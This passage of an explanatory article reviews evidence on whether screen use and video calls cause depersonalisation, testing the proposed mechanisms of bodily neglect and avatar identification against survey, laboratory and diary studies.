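Researchers may need years of data to find out whether screens cause depersonalisation, but they can already test parts of the proposed mechanism. Ciaunica and colleagues offer two explanations for their survey results. One is that screens heavily stimulate the eyes and ears while the body sits still, so bodily signals have less influence. The other is that people shift their attention, and part of their identity, to a virtual world. Ciaunica and colleagues also claim that close contact with other people matters more than simply having contact.

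### A still body and a borrowed one

The first explanation the authors suggest is that gamers neglect their bodily signals. A gamer's fingers repeat the same few movements, the feet rest on the floor and the posture hardly changes, so touch, muscles and joints provide little new information, while the game supplies a constant stream of new sights and sounds. According to the theory, the sense of self depends on bodily signals, so neglecting them would make players feel less embodied and less present in the room.

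The authors apply similar reasoning to video calls. Callers also sit still, and they see the other person on a flat screen, without many of the sensory cues or much of the emotional reward of meeting in person. Sights and sounds from "out there" then draw attention away from signals inside and close to the body.

The weakest step in the argument is from neglecting the body to feeling unreal. Someone engrossed in a novel sits as still as a gamer and may forget their body for hours, but few people would expect novels to cause depersonalisation. In the companion theory about sensory attenuation, being able to forget one's body is even a sign of normal functioning. The explanation therefore needs more than physical stillness and mental absorption.

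The second explanation adds a virtual body that competes with the real one. The authors suggest that once people have disengaged from their own bodily signals, they may become more involved, attentionally and emotionally, in a virtual world than in the real one. On this account, a player who spends the evening controlling a knight comes to treat the knight's body as partly their own and feels less connected to their real body. Readers may also identify with a character, but they don't control the character's movements. The explanation fits games better than video calls, in which people usually see their own face and control no other body.

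### Do people who feel detached lose track of their bodies?

If the first explanation is right, people with more depersonalisation should notice their bodily signals less. Gwyther and colleagues predicted this for their survey, but CDS-29 scores had almost no correlation with how much people said they noticed bodily sensations (r = −0.08). People with higher scores did trust their bodies much less (r = −0.52), as the researchers had also predicted. The researchers concluded that feeling detached has more to do with losing trust in the body than with losing awareness of it.

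This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which sights and sounds displace bodily signals from awareness. A subtler version is still possible, in which people notice the signals but give them less weight. However, that version is hard to reconcile with the attenuation theory, according to which bodily signals carry too much weight in depersonalisation.

The correlation with trust is also partly due to overlap between the questions. One of the trust items is "I am at home in my body", and someone who has just reported that parts of their body seem to belong to someone else is unlikely to agree with it. Among the 223 people who scored at least 50 on the CDS-29, the correlation was weaker but still significant.

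The survey also covered dreams, in which the body lies still while the dreamer is immersed in another world. People with higher CDS-29 scores more often watched their dreams from outside, as if they weren't present (r = 0.28), and had more nightmares (r = 0.33). Some of the detachment seems to continue during sleep, when no screen is involved. But these people also reported more dreams with distinct bodily sensations, such as touch or pain (r = 0.23).

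The researchers suggest that bodily signals people suppress by day may return at night, which would fit the first explanation. This is still speculation. The correlation with bodily sensations in dreams was no longer significant among people who scored at least 50, although correlations are harder to detect in a smaller group with a narrower range of scores.

Movement may affect depersonalisation independently of screen use. Gwyther and colleagues point out that sitting meditation may help some people by making them more aware of their bodies, but may worsen depersonalisation in others because it combines stillness with intense attention to inner sensations.

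Questionnaires measure only how well people think they sense their bodies. In *Blurring the boundaries of the self*, Sansoni, Portingale and colleagues (2026) used a heartbeat-tracking task to test the interoception of 95 young adults and asked them about their Instagram use. If screen use dulls interoception, heavy users should do worse on the task. But the researchers found no significant link between interoception and daily time on Instagram, years of use or use of beauty filters. The sample was small, and scrolling through pictures differs from talking on a video call, but the result does not support the first explanation.

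An experiment at the University of Parma tested another part of the theory, the importance of the space next to the body. It compared 35 people who scored at least 50 on the CDS-29 with 35 who scored 20 or less. Blindfolded participants pressed a key when they felt a pulse on one finger, while a sound seemed to approach them. People usually react faster to touch when the sound is close, so the researchers could use reaction times to estimate where the space near the body begins. They expected high scorers to have a weaker boundary between themselves and the world, but found no difference between the groups in the boundary's distance or sharpness.

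With groups of this size, the test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation nearly half the time, so it can't rule out a modest difference. But it gives no evidence that people who feel detached have lost their sense of the space around them.

The same high scorers did have more trouble with a task about time, in which participants had to decide quickly whether events such as their first day at school or the first moon landing lay in the past or the future. On a measure that combined speed and accuracy, the high scorers did about 18% worse than the low scorers. The low scorers also did better with past events than with future ones, while the high scorers did not. Neither explanation of the lockdown results predicts this, though it fits reports from people with depersonalisation that their memories feel distant. The high-scoring group included more women (29, against 18),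 so gender may account for some of the difference.

### Avatars and unfamiliar faces

The second explanation predicts a link between depersonalisation and how people relate to avatars. Woźniak, McEllin and colleagues (2023), in *Depersonalization Affects Self-Prioritization of Bodily, but Not Abstract Self-Related Information*, tested 180 people with high or low levels of depersonalisation, none of them recruited as patients. The researchers used a well-known bias in which people respond faster and more accurately to things connected with themselves, such as their own name, or even a triangle they have just been told stands for them.

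Both groups showed the usual bias towards the self with names and shapes. With avatar faces, the low scorers again favoured the face that stood for them. The high scorers were more accurate with these faces overall, and faster with those that stood for a stranger. Their results therefore differed because they did unusually well with avatars that stood for a stranger, not simply because they neglected their own.

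This supports a link between depersonalisation and the bodily self, since the groups differed on faces but not on names or abstract shapes. It gives less support to the idea that people lose themselves in an avatar, which might lead high scorers to favour their own avatar's face more strongly than other people do. High scorers might also have been good with avatar faces because they played more games, as high scorers in the lockdown survey did. The bias doesn't seem to measure identification very well, because it didn't correlate with how strongly participants said they identified with their avatar's face.

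High scorers were also more likely to report using avatars of a different gender outside the experiment. Using such avatars might add to estrangement, but people who already feel estranged from their bodies might equally prefer to play as someone unlike themselves.

The published abstract describes a task with avatar faces, but Woźniak's web summary, *Depersonalization and self-representation*, describes participants responding to their own faces, with high scorers showing a much smaller advantage for those faces. That would be a more striking result, because people have known their own face for years and the avatar's for only a short time.

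Another summary on his website, *What happens when I identify with an avatar face?*, covers experiments that come closer to testing the second explanation. Participants were given an unfamiliar face as their avatar and interacted with it briefly. They soon responded faster to things associated with that face, and their brain activity showed a response similar to the one for their own face. In a later experiment, the avatar's face gained the advantage of being "mine", but not the further advantage that comes from decades of looking in mirrors.

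In a preprint by Woźniak, Friebe, Knoblich and Maister, identifying with an avatar also changed how participants pictured their real face, which came to feel slightly less their own. This is the best evidence for the second explanation, because the change followed a task the experimenters set. But a small shift in how people picture their face is very different from months of feeling unreal.

Maister and Ciaunica (2025), in *Self-portrait of a Stranger*, studied how people remember their own faces. They used reverse correlation, in which participants typically look at many pairs of faces altered by random visual noise and choose the one in each pair that looks more like them. Averaging a participant's choices produces a picture of how that person sees themselves "in the mind's eye".

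People with more depersonalisation produced less accurate but more precise pictures of themselves, meaning they had a clear idea of a face that wasn't quite theirs. Independent raters thought these faces looked younger and less emotional than the ones produced by people with little depersonalisation.

A clear but wrong mental image of one's own face may simply be out of date, since the younger, emotionless look went with the CDS-29's questions about strange-feeling memories. That makes it weaker support than it seems to be for the second explanation, as if an avatar had replaced the real face. It is also unclear why video calls would produce such an image, since people who see themselves on screen every day have plenty of chances to correct it.

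None of these experiments on depersonalisation varied how much time people spent on screens, but the Instagram study by Sansoni and colleagues compared people with different habits. It used virtual reality to create the illusion that another face or body was the participant's own. People who had used Instagram for more years were more susceptible to the face illusion, and people who used beauty filters more were more susceptible to the full-body illusion. Earlier experiments had found that people with depersonalisation experiences are more prone to a similar illusion, in which a rubber hand seems to be their own.

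The researchers hypothesise that years of looking at idealised, similar faces may blur the boundary between self and others and gradually erode "bodily identity". This goes well beyond the data. They compared three measures of Instagram use with at least five outcomes and found two significant results, but in 15 or so comparisons, one could easily occur by chance. People who are less sure where their own body ends might also be more drawn to filters in the first place.

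Il Sole 24 Ore's *Too many social media?* describes a study that followed 216 Italian students for only four months. Silvia Casale and two colleagues questioned the students twice and linked problematic social media use to detachment from bodily experience. But problematic use means more than long hours, and the finding doesn't concern video calls.

### Does closeness matter more than contact?

Ciaunica and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem odd for talking to people online to make anyone feel less real, and they cite research suggesting that social media can help people stay connected and well. They respond that close contact may be what matters, which they describe as "staying in touch (literally) with trusted and loved ones". They end by warning of the potential risks of "overly sedentary and hyper-digitalized lifestyle habits".

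The survey did not find that people who met others in person more often reported less depersonalisation, though this would be expected if close contact protects against it. Ciaunica and her colleagues argue that such meetings were too rare to show a pattern, and note that they didn't ask about touch.

The first reply is more convincing for the hours people spent meeting in person during lockdown than for the change in those hours since before the pandemic. People had lost very different amounts of company, and they evidently felt the loss, since those whose in-person meetings had fallen most were more likely to say that lockdown had strongly affected their lives (tau = −0.20). Yet the change in meetings did not correlate with depersonalisation. The second reply is stronger, because someone who stopped having lunch with colleagues may have lost many hours of company but hardly any touch.

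The authors also suggest that people locked down with a loving family may have benefited from the extra time together, while those in conflict with theirs may have suffered. These effects could cancel out, so almost any overall result would then fit the claim. Testing it properly would require asking people about touch and the quality of their relationships.

Stieger, Lewetz and Willinger (2023), in *Face-to-face more important than digital communication for mental health during the pandemic*, offer a better comparison of the two kinds of contact, though not of their effects on depersonalisation. Between October 2020 and June 2021, 411 people, mostly in Germany and Austria, filled in a short questionnaire on their phones every evening for about four weeks. They recorded how long they had spent communicating in person, by video, by text and by telephone, and answered 14 questions about their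 well-being that day, such as whether they had felt happy.

The researchers used the 9,791 completed questionnaires to compare different days in the same person's life, which removes the influence of stable traits such as shyness. They also compared people who generally spent more time on each activity with people who spent less. The table shows the standardised coefficients, which measure how strongly each activity is linked with mental health after adjusting for the other activities. A value of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

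| Time spent on | Same person, different days | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face communication | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Digital text | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Videoconferencing | 0.04 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Telephone | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Physical activity | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Outdoor activity | 0.09 | −0.08 (not significant) |

In-person contact had the strongest link with mental health in both comparisons, which fits the claim that screens are a poor substitute. The direction of cause isn't certain, because people may seek company on days when they already feel well. But the results give no sign that video calls did harm, and people felt very slightly better on days when they made more of them.

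People who generally texted more had better mental health, while the link for video calls was weaker and not significant. This is hard to reconcile with part of the first explanation. If video calls were a problem because they lack the sensory richness of a real meeting, text messages should be worse, since they convey no voice or face. The results fit better with the idea that too much sight and sound is the problem. Stieger and colleagues also suggest that video calls may be tiring and that many of them may have been for work.

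Their figures also cast doubt on the null result in "Zoomed out". Their participants averaged almost five hours of face-to-face communication a day, even though about 40% were single and living alone. The lockdown survey's median was under an hour a week at home. The samples differ, and a few very sociable people can raise an average, but the contrast strengthens the suspicion that many of the survey's respondents counted only visitors and left out their partners and families. Those are the people they were most likely to touch, so the null result is weak evidence about close contact at home.

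Stieger's results are also relevant to the claim about "trusted and loved ones". The team recorded time with family, friends and other people separately, and found only weak evidence that it mattered whom participants communicated with. If closeness were the main factor, time with family and friends should have differed more clearly from time with other people. But this was a study of general well-being, and its daily questionnaire didn't ask about touch either.
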